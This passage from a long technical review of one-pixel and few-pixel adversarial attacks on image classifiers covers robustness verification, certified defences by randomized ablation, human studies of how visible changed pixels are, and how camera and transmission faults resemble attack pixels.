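Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report exact one-pixel results for eight small networks, using the first 100 test pictures of each dataset. One CIFAR-10 network, ConvSmallPGD, labelled 70 pictures correctly, and 61 of those are robust to every possible one-pixel change. Its robust accuracy on these 100 pictures is therefore exactly 61%, and no better one-pixel attack can lower it. Changing one pixel can break the other nine, which are 13% of the correctly labelled pictures. Su and colleagues found a larger share, 23 to 35%, on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but they tested different networks, and ConvSmallPGD's name indicates that its training included attacked pictures.

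On five MNIST networks, 95 to 99% of the correctly labelled digits were robust to any one-pixel change. On two networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, the shares were 90% and 97%.

These results depended on the division into smaller sets. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied their improved bounds to the whole picture at once, they could not prove that any of the CIFAR-10 pictures were robust to a one-pixel change, although 61 of them are.

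Deng and colleagues tested larger budgets. They first used σ-zero to find pictures that an attack could break, but for CIFAR-10 they took known attacks from earlier work. They then gave their verifier up to 30 minutes for each remaining picture, on a server with four H100 graphics processors. Of the eleven networks they tested at k = 6, the table shows those with the highest and lowest shares of proofs. Both are convolutional. The MNIST network has 3,604 neurons and labelled 94 of 100 pictures correctly, and the Fashion-MNIST network has 4,504 neurons and labelled 86 of 100 correctly.

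| Network | k | Broken by an attack | Proved robust | Remaining | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 10 | 84 | 0 | 9 s |
| MNIST | 4 | 20 | 74 | 0 | 20 s |
| MNIST | 5 | 27 | 67 | 0 | 49 s |
| MNIST | 6 | 32 | 55 | 7 | 131 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 18 | 68 | 0 | 17 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 26 | 54 | 6 | 135 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 32 | 32 | 22 | 305 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 39 | 4 | 43 | 602 s |

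On the remaining pictures, the verifier either ran out of time or found an attack itself. When no pictures remain, the robust accuracy is known exactly. For the MNIST network at k = 5, it is 67%. For the Fashion-MNIST network at k = 6, it could be anywhere from 4% to 47%.

Across all their networks, Deng and colleagues proved robustness for 99.8% of the pictures without a known attack at k = 3, 98.8% at k = 4, 86.6% at k = 5 and 57% at k = 6. These percentages exclude pictures with a known attack, so they measure the verifier's success rate, not the networks' robustness. Verifiers have improved a lot since 2024. At k = 5, the new verifier verified 641 of the 740 pictures without a known attack within the time limit, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the improved bounds and 100 for the original CoVerD.

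Colour pictures and bigger networks remain difficult to verify. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tried only ten pictures, at k = 3. The network labelled nine correctly, and attacks from the earlier work changed its label on four of those. The verifier proved four of the other five robust, in about five minutes each. On the largest network in the study, with 34,688 neurons, it proved eight of nine MNIST digits robust at k = 3, taking 13 minutes per proof. A standard ImageNet network has millions of neurons and 50,176 input pixels, far more than these methods can handle. Each proof also holds for only one picture.

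### A vote among copies with most pixels missing

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) obtained guarantees on ImageNet with a method that doesn't depend on the network's internal workings. They make thousands of copies of the picture, each keeping a few random pixels and marking the rest as missing. A network trained on such copies labels each one, and the most common label becomes the prediction. If an attacker changes a handful of pixels, most copies don't contain any of them, so most of the labels stay the same.

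How many votes can change is a matter of counting. Suppose the picture has n pixels, each copy keeps q of them, and the attacker changes k. There are C(n, q) possible copies, where C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q things from n. Of these, C(n − k, q) contain none of the changed pixels. Such a copy is identical whether it comes from the original picture or the altered one, so the network gives it the same label. The attacker can therefore influence at most this share of the copies:

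Δ = 1 − C(n − k, q) / C(n, q)

In the worst case, all of those copies switch their votes from the winning label to the same rival. The winner still has a majority if its original share of the votes was more than 50% + Δ. The argument holds whatever colours the attacker chooses and however the network works.

If a picture has ten pixels and each copy keeps two of them, there are 45 possible copies, and the classifier's label for each counts as one vote. Any given pixel appears in nine copies, so changing it can affect at most nine votes, or 20%. If "dog" had 32 votes, it keeps at least 23 and still wins. With 31 votes, it might drop to 22, which is less than half, so the guarantee fails. Changing two pixels can affect up to 17 votes, so "dog" would need at least 40 for the guarantee to hold.

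A real picture has too many possible copies to label them all, so Levine and Feizi sampled them at random. They used 1,000 copies to identify the winning label and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the votes, taking the low end of a 95% confidence interval. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike an exact proof. Using 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence did not change their median results on MNIST or ImageNet.

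### Certified pixels and lost accuracy

The median in the table is the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of all test pictures have a guaranteed correct label. Pictures that the voting system gets wrong are counted as having no guarantee.

| Dataset | Pixels kept per copy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All (ordinary network) | 93.0% | – |
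| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 74.2% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet | All (ordinary network) | 76.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8% | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 |

With 75 pixels kept, at least half of the CIFAR-10 pictures are safe against any change of seven pixels. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled only 5.7% of pictures correctly when attackers changed five pixels. But the voting system mislabels more than a fifth of unaltered pictures, about three times as many as the ordinary network.

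Keeping more pixels makes each vote more accurate but gives the attacker more influence, which limits how many changed pixels the method can certify. On CIFAR-10 with 75 pixels kept, seven changed pixels can affect 41.4% of the copies, so the winner needs 91.4% of the votes. Nine changed pixels can affect 49.7%, and ten can affect more than half, so even a unanimous vote can't certify ten. On ImageNet with 1,000 pixels kept, the limit is 34. In a test on 400 ImageNet pictures, the system labelled 61% correctly. The median certificate among those was 33 pixels, so more accurate votes on them could raise the median by at most one pixel. A substantially larger certificate would require keeping fewer pixels, which makes the copies harder to label.

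Marking the missing pixels as missing proved important. In the same year, Lee and colleagues published a similar method that replaced those pixels with random colours, so the network could not tell which pixels were genuine. It certified a median of four pixels on MNIST, compared with eight for ablation. On ImageNet, it certified one colour channel of one pixel, while ablation certified 16 whole pixels.

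The certificates probably understate how robust the voting system is. On MNIST, with 45 of 784 pixels kept, the system had an accuracy of 96.7% and a median certificate of eight pixels. On a sample of 275 digits, the Pointwise attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the vote, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence in that comparison. The true median for the voting system lies between eight and 31, since a better attack might need fewer changes and a better proof might certify more pixels.

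In 2020, Levine and Feizi extended the approach to patches, but a guarantee against patches doesn't cover the same number of scattered pixels. In 2026, Deng and colleagues still describe ablation methods as needing a lot of computation, because each prediction takes many passes through the network instead of one. The guarantee applies to the voting system as a whole, so anyone who goes back to the ordinary network to recover the lost speed and accuracy loses the guarantee.

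## How visible the changed pixels are to people

People may notice an attack even when it changes only a few pixels, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Su and colleagues treat a low pixel count as a way to hide an attack, and Morshed and colleagues call the one-pixel change imperceptible. Croce and Hein, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, print an ImageNet picture with changes to 0.04% of its pixels, about 20 out of 50,176, and call those pixels "clearly visible". Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report that they often can't tell the altered picture from the original, but can sometimes see the changed pixel.

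Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the pictures. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan were describing their weakest changes. Su and colleagues circled the changed pixels in red in their ImageNet examples, evidently expecting readers to have trouble finding them. Morshed and colleagues are also inconsistent, because elsewhere in their review they call the stealthiness of one-pixel attacks controversial.

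### Size, contrast and surroundings

A typical desktop monitor has pixels about 0.26 mm wide. From 60 cm away, one pixel spans an angle of 0.26/600 radians, or about 1.5 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). A person with normal eyesight can just separate details about one arcminute apart, so a single pixel is close to the limit of what the eye can resolve. The angle depends on the display and on how far away the viewer sits:

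| Display | Pixel width | Viewing distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, picture at actual size | 0.26 mm | 60 cm | 1.5 arcminutes |
| Monitor, picture at actual size | 0.26 mm | 120 cm | 0.7 arcminutes |
| Phone with a dense screen, actual size | 0.055 mm | 30 cm | 0.6 arcminutes |
| Monitor, CIFAR-10 picture enlarged to 8 cm | 2.5 mm | 60 cm | 14 arcminutes |

A dot can be visible even when it is too small for the eye to make out its shape. Stars span far less than an arcminute, but people see them because they are bright against a dark sky. The visibility of dots this small depends roughly on their contrast multiplied by their area. Doubling the viewing distance cuts the apparent area to a quarter, so the dot needs about four times the contrast to be equally visible. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 8 mm wide at actual size on a monitor with pixels about 0.25 mm wide, so people usually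 enlarge them, which turns a changed pixel into a coloured square that is hard to miss on a plain background.

Amplitude is only a rough guide to contrast because screen brightness does not rise in proportion to the channel values. On a standard screen, a pixel that goes from a dark grey of 60 to 210 becomes about 14 times as bright as its unchanged neighbours. A pixel that goes from 105 to 255 also changes by 150 levels but becomes only about seven times as bright. The channels also contribute unequally, with green providing about 72% of the brightness of white, red 21% and blue 7%. A yellow pixel on a white background differs from it only in blue, so it is easy to overlook, but it stands out on dark tissue. Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen write in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images* that the bright yellow pixels from their earlier attack on the breast-cancer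 classifier were easy to spot, though less prominent from a distance.

How visible a changed pixel is also depends on its surroundings. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels are almost identical, so even a small change shows. In grass or gravel, neighbouring pixels may already differ by dozens of levels, so a changed pixel has to differ by more than that before people notice it.

### Tests with viewers

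Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how large a change must be before people notice it. They recruited 68 people online and showed them pictures of a panda, a macaw and a cat at 299×299 pixels. Each press of an arrow key moved a fixed set of channel values one level further from the original, up to 128 levels. Participants stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. They could go back to the original at any time, or give up if they saw no change.

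Four of the 34 trials tested attention by making a clean picture suddenly very noisy at step 20, and participants had to submit it within two steps. Sen and colleagues kept only the 42 people who passed all four. The table gives the median amplitude at which those participants noticed a change.

| What changed | Picture | Median amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| All channels of 96 scattered pixels | Panda | 31 |
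| Red channel of 288 scattered pixels | Cat | 62 |
| Red channel of 288 pixels around the eyes | Cat | 37 |
| All channels of an 8×12 block | Cat | 35 |
| All channels of a 101×101 block | Cat | 12 |
| All channels of every pixel | Macaw | 8.5 |

When only the red channel of a single pixel changed, many participants gave up without noticing anything, even with a change of 128 levels. This was the closest the experiment came to a one-pixel attack, but it understates how visible such an attack would be, because an attacker can change all three channels, and by more than 128 levels.

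The 96 scattered pixels are more informative about attacks that change more pixels. They make up 0.1% of the picture, the same share as the 50-pixel attacks on ImageNet, and half of the participants noticed them by the time each channel had changed by 31 levels. An attack that uses only extreme colours usually changes pixels much more than that, so a person who can compare the two pictures should normally see the dots. But the participants knew that the picture was changing and could watch it happen. The dots are harder to notice for someone who sees only the altered picture.

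Park, Yeon and colleagues (2025) tested 107 people on that harder task in *Practical Adversarial Attacks Imperceptible to Humans in Visual Recognition*. They gave participants a basic introduction to adversarial attacks, then showed them 105 CIFAR-10 pictures in an online survey. Fifteen pictures were unaltered, 15 came from a one-pixel attack and 75 came from other attacks. Participants said whether each picture appeared to be an adversarial example.

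Participants flagged about 43% of the one-pixel pictures as altered, but they also flagged about 11% of the unaltered pictures. If they guessed wrongly at the same rate on the one-pixel pictures, they noticed something in about 35% of them. Park and colleagues also designed an attack that finds all pixels of nearly the same colour and changes them to a single, similar colour. Participants flagged only 17 to 28% of those pictures, although this attack can change far more pixels. Each type of attack was represented by 15 different pictures, so a few unusually conspicuous dots could account for part of the difference.

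The survey question combines seeing the dot with suspecting an attack, so a participant who saw a dot but took it for a fault could have answered "no". The introduction may have had the opposite effect by making people more suspicious than usual. Park and colleagues also caution that the low resolution of CIFAR-10 can affect what people see, and recommend tests on larger pictures.

In *OPA2D*, Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2021) tried to make the one-pixel attack less noticeable. About 81% of their participants noticed the existing attack, and about 49% noticed the new version. According to a review by Morshed and colleagues, the new version reduced the colour distance by 20%. But they confuse the results of the viewing test. They list the 81% among the strengths of *OPA2D* as a defence, and they put 49.41% in a column of attack success rates, although that figure is almost certainly the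 share of people who noticed the new version.

The drop from 81% to 49% suggests that a modest change in colour can hide many one-pixel attacks, but neither percentage means much without the false-alarm rate. If participants also flagged 40% of unaltered pictures, for example, 49% would be only slightly better than guessing.

The two studies also give very different detection rates for the ordinary one-pixel attack, 81% and 43%, although both used CIFAR-10. The wording of the question, the size of the pictures on screen and the chance to compare them with the originals could each have a large effect. Even the lower rate is well above the 11% of unaltered pictures that participants flagged, so it is hard to call the attack imperceptible. But people also missed many of the changed pixels, so the change isn't always clearly visible.

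### Why image-quality scores mislead

Many researchers calculate an image-quality score instead of testing viewers. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared changes over all channel values in the picture:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher score means a smaller average change. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel by 150 levels in all three colour channels. In a 32×32 picture, the mean squared error (MSE) is 150²/1,024, or about 22, and the PSNR is 34.7 dB. In a 227×227 picture, the MSE is 150²/51,529, or about 0.44, and the PSNR is 51.7 dB. If the pixel's original colour and its neighbours are the same in both pictures, the changed pixel stands out equally at the same magnification. The score is 17 dB higher in the larger picture only because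 the average includes more unchanged pixels.

Changing 44% of the larger picture's channel values by one level each also gives 51.7 dB, and practically nobody would see the change.

PSNR therefore can't show that a one-pixel attack is invisible. Even changing a pixel from pure black to pure white leaves a PSNR of 30.1 dB at 32×32 and 47.1 dB at 227×227. Scores of 30 to 50 dB usually count as good quality for a compressed picture. Morshed and colleagues quote the same range for a method that hides data in single pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures, but these are 32×32, so almost any one-pixel change to them would reach the bottom of that range.

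The structural similarity index (SSIM) has a similar weakness because it compares brightness, contrast and structure within small overlapping windows, then averages the results. With the common window size of 11×11, a pixel near the middle of a 227×227 picture appears in only 121 of 47,089 windows. If all 121 scored 0 and the rest scored 1, the average would still be 0.997.

### Distance is not the same as visibility

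The L0, L2 and L∞ measures belong to a family called Lp-norms. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that researchers should not use them to judge whether two pictures look alike. Two pictures can be far apart by these measures and still look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which changes many pixel values but which people barely notice. Sharif and colleagues add that a small distance doesn't guarantee that two pictures look alike. In their experiments, people could put two altered thumbnails into different categories even though both were at the same L0, L2 or L∞ distance from the original.

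Sen and colleagues object that this was a test of recognition. A person can notice a dot on a picture of a dog long before the picture stops looking like a dog. Their own experiment tests noticing directly, and it gives two reasons to reject distance as a measure of visibility:

- If visibility depended only on the L0 count, people would always notice changes above some number of pixels and never notice changes below it. Instead, the amplitude decided whether they noticed, for blocks and for scattered pixels alike.
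- Changing 288 red values by the same amplitude gives the same distance on every Lp-norm, wherever the pixels are. But in the cat picture, people noticed the change at a median of 37 levels around the eyes and 62 levels when the pixels were scattered.

Sen and colleagues suggest that people look at the eyes first. The pixels around the eyes were also closer together, which may have made them easier to see regardless of attention. Under either explanation, a measure of visibility must account for the pixels' positions. The best approximation they found was the L3 norm, which cubes the differences instead of squaring them, but it did not match the human results either.

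In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people picked the five altered pictures that looked closest to an original. They largely agreed with one another, but their ranking differed from one based on the sum of the amplitudes. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports better results for LPIPS, which measures the distance between two pictures by how a trained network responds to them. When calculated with AlexNet, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with human perception of the altered pictures. That study covered changes such as small shifts in colour, distortions of shape and compression effects, but not few-pixel attacks, so LPIPS may not be as reliable for isolated dots.

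### What it costs to hide the changes

An attacker who wants to hide the changed pixels usually has to avoid extreme colours. Su, Vargas and Sakurai later did this in *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution* by penalising large distortions in their search. The changed pixels were less noticeable, but the attack needed more of them.

The same amplitude limit for every pixel doesn't always work. Croce and Hein tried a limit of 5% of the full range on ImageNet, or about 13 levels, and some of the changed pixels were still visible against plain backgrounds or neighbours of a different colour. They therefore designed the σ-map, which gives each pixel its own limit based on its surroundings:

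1. Scale the channel values to run from 0 to 1. For each channel, calculate the standard deviation of three values: the pixel and its left and right neighbours.
2. Do the same for the pixel and its neighbours above and below.
3. Take the square root of the smaller standard deviation. The result is σ.
4. Change the channel's value x to y = (1 + λσ)x. The attacker chooses λ, which must be the same for all three channels and lie between −κ and κ. For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein set κ to 0.4.

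In an area of uniform colour, both standard deviations are zero, so the pixel can't change. A pixel on a perfectly vertical edge, such as the side of a building against the sky, can't change either. The values there differ from left to right but not from top to bottom, so the smaller standard deviation is still zero. Croce and Hein forbid these changes because a dot that interrupts a straight horizontal or vertical edge is easy to spot.

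Suppose a channel has a value of 0.5 at the pixel, 0.3 to the left, 0.7 to the right, 0.45 above and 0.55 below. The standard deviation is 0.163 horizontally and 0.041 vertically, and σ is the square root of the smaller, or about 0.20. The largest change is 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.04, or about 10 levels. Without the square root, it would be only about two levels. An unrestricted attacker could change the same value by 127 levels. Because λ is the same for all channels, the pixel mainly gets brighter or darker and roughly keeps its colour. A pure black pixel can't change, because multiplying zero leaves it at zero.

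Croce and Hein show the same pictures under all three kinds of limit. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of changed pixels.

| Picture | Any colour | Same limit everywhere | σ-map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First CIFAR-10 example | 2 (0.2%) | 12 (1.2%) | 81 (7.9%) |
| Second CIFAR-10 example | 1 (0.098%) | 6 (0.59%) | 34 (3.3%) |
| ImageNet example | 20 (0.04%) | 1,350 (2.7%) | 1,350 (2.7%) |

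In these examples, attacks that used the σ-map to hide their changes needed between 34 and about 70 times as many pixels as attacks that could use any colour. In the ImageNet example, the attacks with the uniform limit and the σ-map changed the same share of the picture, but Croce and Hein found only the changes under the uniform limit easy to see. They judged this from enlarged examples rather than a test with viewers, so the evidence that the σ-map needs more pixels is stronger than the evidence that it hides changes from people.

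The hidden attack also fails more often, succeeding 50 to 70% of the time on standard models. The next table compares robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack of each kind that Croce and Hein tried. The hidden attack was usually weaker, even with ten times as many pixels.

| Training | 10 pixels, any colour | 100 pixels, σ-map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| Against small L∞ changes | 10.8% | 50.4% |
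| Against small L2 changes | 13.8% | 53.2% |
| Against few-pixel changes of any colour | 46.0% | 34.6% |
| Against σ-map changes | 5.6% | 62.8% |

Training a network against conspicuous pixel changes gave little protection against hidden ones, and the reverse gave almost none, so a network may need training against both. Training against small changes to the whole picture helped more with the hidden attack, perhaps because that attack's σ-map changes are also small.

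Korpihalkola and colleagues tried to hide a single changed pixel in pathology tiles. Their search gave 60% of the weight to fooling the network and 40% to matching the average colour of the eight neighbouring pixels. Matching the average doesn't always hide the pixel, since a mid-grey pixel in a black-and-white checkerboard matches the average exactly but still stands out. In the tissue pictures, the search replaced bright yellow with brown, which was closer to the surrounding reds.

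This attack lowered the score below 0.5 for between 10 and 20% of 1,771 mitosis tiles, and the median score fell only from 0.98 to 0.94. The earlier attack, which could use any colour, had succeeded on 64% of all the mitosis tiles. The search settings also differed, so the restriction on colour may not explain the whole drop in success rate.

In the other direction, the hidden attack did not raise the score of any of 2,849 normal tiles to 0.5. It mostly used black pixels close to other dark ones, which Korpihalkola and colleagues think people could easily miss. An attacker who may change only one pixel can't make up for a weaker colour by changing more pixels, so hiding the change lowers the success rate.

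## Camera and coding faults that look the same

Faults in sensors, memory chips and data links all produce isolated pixels of the wrong colour. A viewer who notices an attacker's pixels could mistake them for one of these faults and not report the attack.

### Faults in the sensor

A camera sensor is a grid of cells that each turn light into an electric charge, which the camera measures and stores as a number. A dead cell gives no signal and leaves a black pixel. A stuck cell always gives the same value. A hot cell responds to light but adds a signal of its own, so its pixel is too bright.

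Nearly all the defects that develop during a sensor's life are hot pixels. Jöchl and Uhl (2025), in *Temporal Image Forensics*, cite five studies in which no pixel had completely stopped responding to light. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues, in *Hot Pixel Behavior as Pixel Size Reduces*, found that pixels that seem stuck at a high value are really hot pixels with a fixed offset. One model of a pixel's value is:

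value = m × (I·t + D·t + c)

Here, I is the light that reaches the pixel, t is the exposure time, D is the dark current (charge that builds up without any light), c is the offset and m is the amplification, which photographers set as ISO. In a healthy pixel, D and c are zero. Suppose a hot pixel has a dark current of 100 levels per second and an offset of 5 levels. In a daylight exposure of a hundredth of a second, it is 6 levels too bright, which few people would notice. In a one-second exposure at night, it is 105 levels too bright, about as large a change as in a one-pixel attack. With 16 times the amplification, it is 96 levels too bright even in the short exposure.

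Hot pixels look most like an attack in pictures taken in poor light. In one test that Jöchl and Uhl cite, raising the ISO from 100 to 1600 increased the number of noticeable defects from 34 to 250. Even at ISO 1600, only 2 to 3% of the defective pixels reached the maximum value.

Cosmic radiation seems to be the main cause of new sensor defects, because its neutrons knock atoms out of place in the silicon. Researchers stored sensors near sea level, in a laboratory at 3,450 metres and on aircraft. Neutrons are about ten times as common at the laboratory's altitude as at sea level and about 100 times as common in flight, and the number of new defects rose by similar factors. Sensors in a shielded underground laboratory developed far fewer strong defects but almost as many weak ones, so radiation is probably not the only cause. A particle can also leave a bright dot in a single exposure without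 damaging the sensor.

In one study, sensors gained 0.035 defects per megapixel each month. At that rate, a 20-megapixel camera would gain about eight defects a year and 42 in five years, or about one defect for every 480,000 pixels. *Identification of in-field defect development in digital image sensors* (Dudas, Wu and colleagues, 2007) reports significant numbers of such defects in four out of five high-end cameras.

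Smaller pixels develop more defects. In an empirical formula for CMOS sensors, the type in most current cameras, the number of new defects per square millimetre is proportional to S^−3.03, where S is the pixel width. Halving the width multiplies that number by about eight, but four times as many pixels then fit into the same area, so the risk for each pixel only about doubles. Jöchl and Uhl checked the formula against eight cameras and found that it fitted only partly. One Nikon gained defects three to five times as fast as predicted.

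Defects can become far more common in space. The survey *On-Orbit Degradation of Solar Instruments* (2013) describes an instrument with about 7,800 hot pixels in each quarter of its sensor by April 2012. That was 1.5% of the imaging area, a larger share than most few-pixel attacks change.

### Errors in memory and transmission

Digital faults can produce dots too. An 8-bit channel value is a sum of the numbers 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and each bit records whether one of them is included. A fault that flips the top bit changes the value by 128. A dark 60 (00111100 in binary) becomes a light 188 (10111100), and a light 210 becomes a dark 82. That shift is close to the average of 100 to 115 levels per channel that Su and colleagues measured in their one-pixel attacks.

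Random bit errors resemble single-pixel attacks less closely than they seem to. Only one bit in eight is a top bit, and flipping a random bit changes the value by about 32 levels on average. A single error also affects only one channel. Flipping the top bit of red in a dark grey pixel (60, 60, 60) produces a reddish (188, 60, 60), an average change of only 43 levels across the three channels. Changing all three channels by 128 would take three separate errors in the same pixel.

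An uncompressed colour picture of 224×224 pixels contains about 1.2 million bits. If a link flips one bit in a million and nothing corrects the errors, about one picture in seven will have the top bit wrong in at least one colour value. Most modern links detect such errors and send the data again.

A faulty memory cell may always hold the same bit. If the top bit of a value is stuck at 1, any value below 128 rises by 128, while higher values stay the same. This produces a dot only when that part of the picture is dark. The dot stays in the same place if the software always stores pictures at the same memory address.

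### Would a viewer blame the equipment?

Visible dots can arguably still escape suspicion because they resemble faults that people have seen before. Such faults are much more common than attacks, so a viewer who sees a dot has good reason to think of a fault first. That viewer would not investigate, and the attack would succeed even though the dot was noticed.

Even if every attack leaves a dot, a viewer who sees one can reasonably blame the equipment. Suppose that one picture in 100,000 has been attacked and that one ordinary picture in 100 has a dot because of a fault. Then only about one in 1,000 pictures with dots has been attacked, and a viewer who always blames the equipment is right 99.9% of the time. The viewer would have much more reason to suspect an attack in a collection where faults almost never cause dots.

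Published works come close to making this argument. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) notes that people can see a one-pixel change and that it usually looks like an artifact, but does not say what a viewer would conclude from it. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples* (2022) describes salt-and-pepper noise as visually similar to adversarial changes, but is concerned that software might confuse the two. In its tests, adding noise to clean ImageNet pictures slightly lowered the accuracy of two attack detectors and made a third unstable. The weakest noise had a density of 10%, which is far more than a few pixels.

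Korpihalkola and colleagues write that transmission errors affecting one pixel could also mislead their breast-cancer network, though they don't suggest that a pathologist would mistake their yellow pixels for such errors. They point out that an attacker could insert the pixels just before the analysis. In that case, nobody might look at the altered picture.

No researchers seem to have published an experiment in which they showed people these dots and asked what had caused them. The viewing test by Park and colleagues came closest, but its single question combined noticing a change with suspecting an attack. The argument therefore rests only on the resemblance between the dots and real faults. To test it properly, researchers would need to mix attacked pictures with pictures that contain real faults, and ask viewers to explain anything odd before mentioning attacks to them.

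Even if viewers blame the equipment, the attacker may not benefit. A technician who suspects a faulty scanner may clean it and scan the slide again, which removes the attacker's pixel. The attacker also needs viewers to consider the fault too minor to matter. Viewers would probably dismiss a single dot in a holiday photograph as a minor fault, but they may not do so with a dot in a medical image.

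### Where the resemblance breaks down

A permanent sensor defect appears in the same place in every picture from the same camera. An attacker who searches for the best pixel in each picture will usually change different places, so anyone with several pictures from the camera can compare them to tell a defect from an attack. They can also take a picture with the shutter closed, which shows hot pixels as bright dots on black, but neither check is possible for someone with only one picture.

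An attacker could put the change on top of an existing defect, but could not then choose its position. When Vargas and Su moved successful one-pixel changes to random positions, only 3 to 5% still worked. Searching again for the best colour at the fixed position might work more often. Comparing pictures can also fail, because some real defects come and go. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026) lists 24 hot or cold pixels on one sensor, and 14 that flash or flicker.

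Colour is another difference. In most colour cameras, each sensor cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, describe the usual pattern, in which each 2×2 group of cells has two green filters, one red and one blue. Software then estimates the two missing colours of each pixel from its neighbours, a step known as demosaicing. In the simplest version, which averages the nearest cells of each colour, a red cell that is 200 levels too bright raises the red values around it as follows:

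| +50 | +100 | +50 |
|---|---|---|
| +100 | +200 | +100 |
| +50 | +100 | +50 |

A hot cell behind a red filter produces a soft red blot of nine pixels in the finished picture. A hot cell behind a green filter affects only five pixels, because its diagonal neighbours are green cells with their own measurements. Neither produces a single sharp white pixel.

The pure yellow pixels in the attack on the breast-cancer network look little like the effect of a hot cell in a camera with colour filters. A hot cell adds signal in one colour, while turning pink tissue yellow requires the blue value to fall to zero. The attack also leaves the neighbouring pixels unchanged, whereas demosaicing would spread a hot cell's error to them. A greyscale sensor has no colour filters and needs no demosaicing, so an extra white pixel in an X-ray image could look much more like a real defect.

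Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage*, show that demosaicing and JPEG compression can spread two defects within the same 5×5 area over a 16×16 block. A 20-megapixel camera with 128 hot pixels has about a 4% chance of containing such a pair. They estimate that a camera could collect that many hot pixels in 1.4 years at ISO 6400 or 3.2 years at ISO 3200. Those times are hard to reconcile with their own formula, because doubling the ISO cuts the wait by more than half in the estimates but should cut it by only about 30% under the formula. Meneses (2022), in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*, calls it a misconception that a small number of hot pixels does little harm to a picture.

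Many cameras mask sensor defects before anyone sees them. According to *Do more camera pixels result in a better picture?* (Chapman, Koren and Koren, 2012), manufacturers correct the defects present when a sensor leaves the factory, but later ones are too expensive to fix. Better cameras can still replace a defective pixel's value with an estimate from its neighbours. In the tests by Jöchl and Uhl, two Pentax cameras showed no new defects at ISO 3200, most likely because they suppress defects automatically at high ISO. A bright dot in a picture from such a camera is therefore more suspicious than one would expect from the number of defects on its sensor.

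Shrinking a photograph also hides sensor defects. When software reduces a 20-megapixel photograph to 224×224 pixels by averaging, each new pixel combines about 400 old ones. A hot pixel that was 200 levels too bright then raises the new pixel by only half a level. But in most experiments, attackers change the picture after it is shrunk, so their dots keep their full strength. Such a dot would correspond to a faulty patch of about 20×20 sensor cells. Some software picks out individual pixels instead of averaging, so a hot pixel can occasionally survive at full strength.

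According to *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), a defect in the electronics that read out the sensor can leave a whole row or column of pixels black or saturated, rather than producing dots.

Damage to a compressed file looks different again. JPEG represents each 8×8 block of pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, so one wrong number usually changes the whole block. The codes for these numbers vary in length, so a single wrong bit can make the decoder misread where the next code starts. The file also records each block's average brightness as a difference from the previous block's, so an error carries forward until the decoder can start afresh. These errors produce misplaced blocks and bands of the wrong colour. Video formats build most frames partly from other frames, so the damage can also smear and persist.

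The tissue tiles that Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked were PNG files, which use lossless compression and contain checksums. A flipped bit makes the checksum fail, and the decoder will usually report an error or garble part of the picture. A single yellow pixel in an otherwise intact PNG is therefore very unlikely to come from damage to the file, although a fault could have produced it before the software saved the picture.

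The table compares these faults with a typical attack that may use any colour.

| Fault | Usual appearance | Resemblance to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bit error or bad memory cell, uncompressed picture | Isolated pixel, usually wrong in one channel | Good |
| Hot cell or particle hit, greyscale sensor at full resolution | Isolated bright pixel | Good |
| Hot cell, colour sensor | Soft blot in one colour | Fair from a distance, poor when enlarged |
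| Readout fault | Black or saturated line | Poor |
| Damaged JPEG or video data | Blocks, bands and streaks | Poor |

An attacker who knew which camera had supposedly taken a picture could imitate its faults more closely, for example by spreading one colour over nine pixels. This would restrict the positions and colours available to the attacker, and would probably make the attack fail more often.

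### Does accidental noise fool classifiers?

If dots from faults often changed a classifier's label, attackers would hardly need to search for the right pixels. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested how random dots affect a commercial service that returns several labels for each picture. They added salt-and-pepper noise at a density of 5%, then raised it by 5 percentage points at a time until none of the labels matched the originals.

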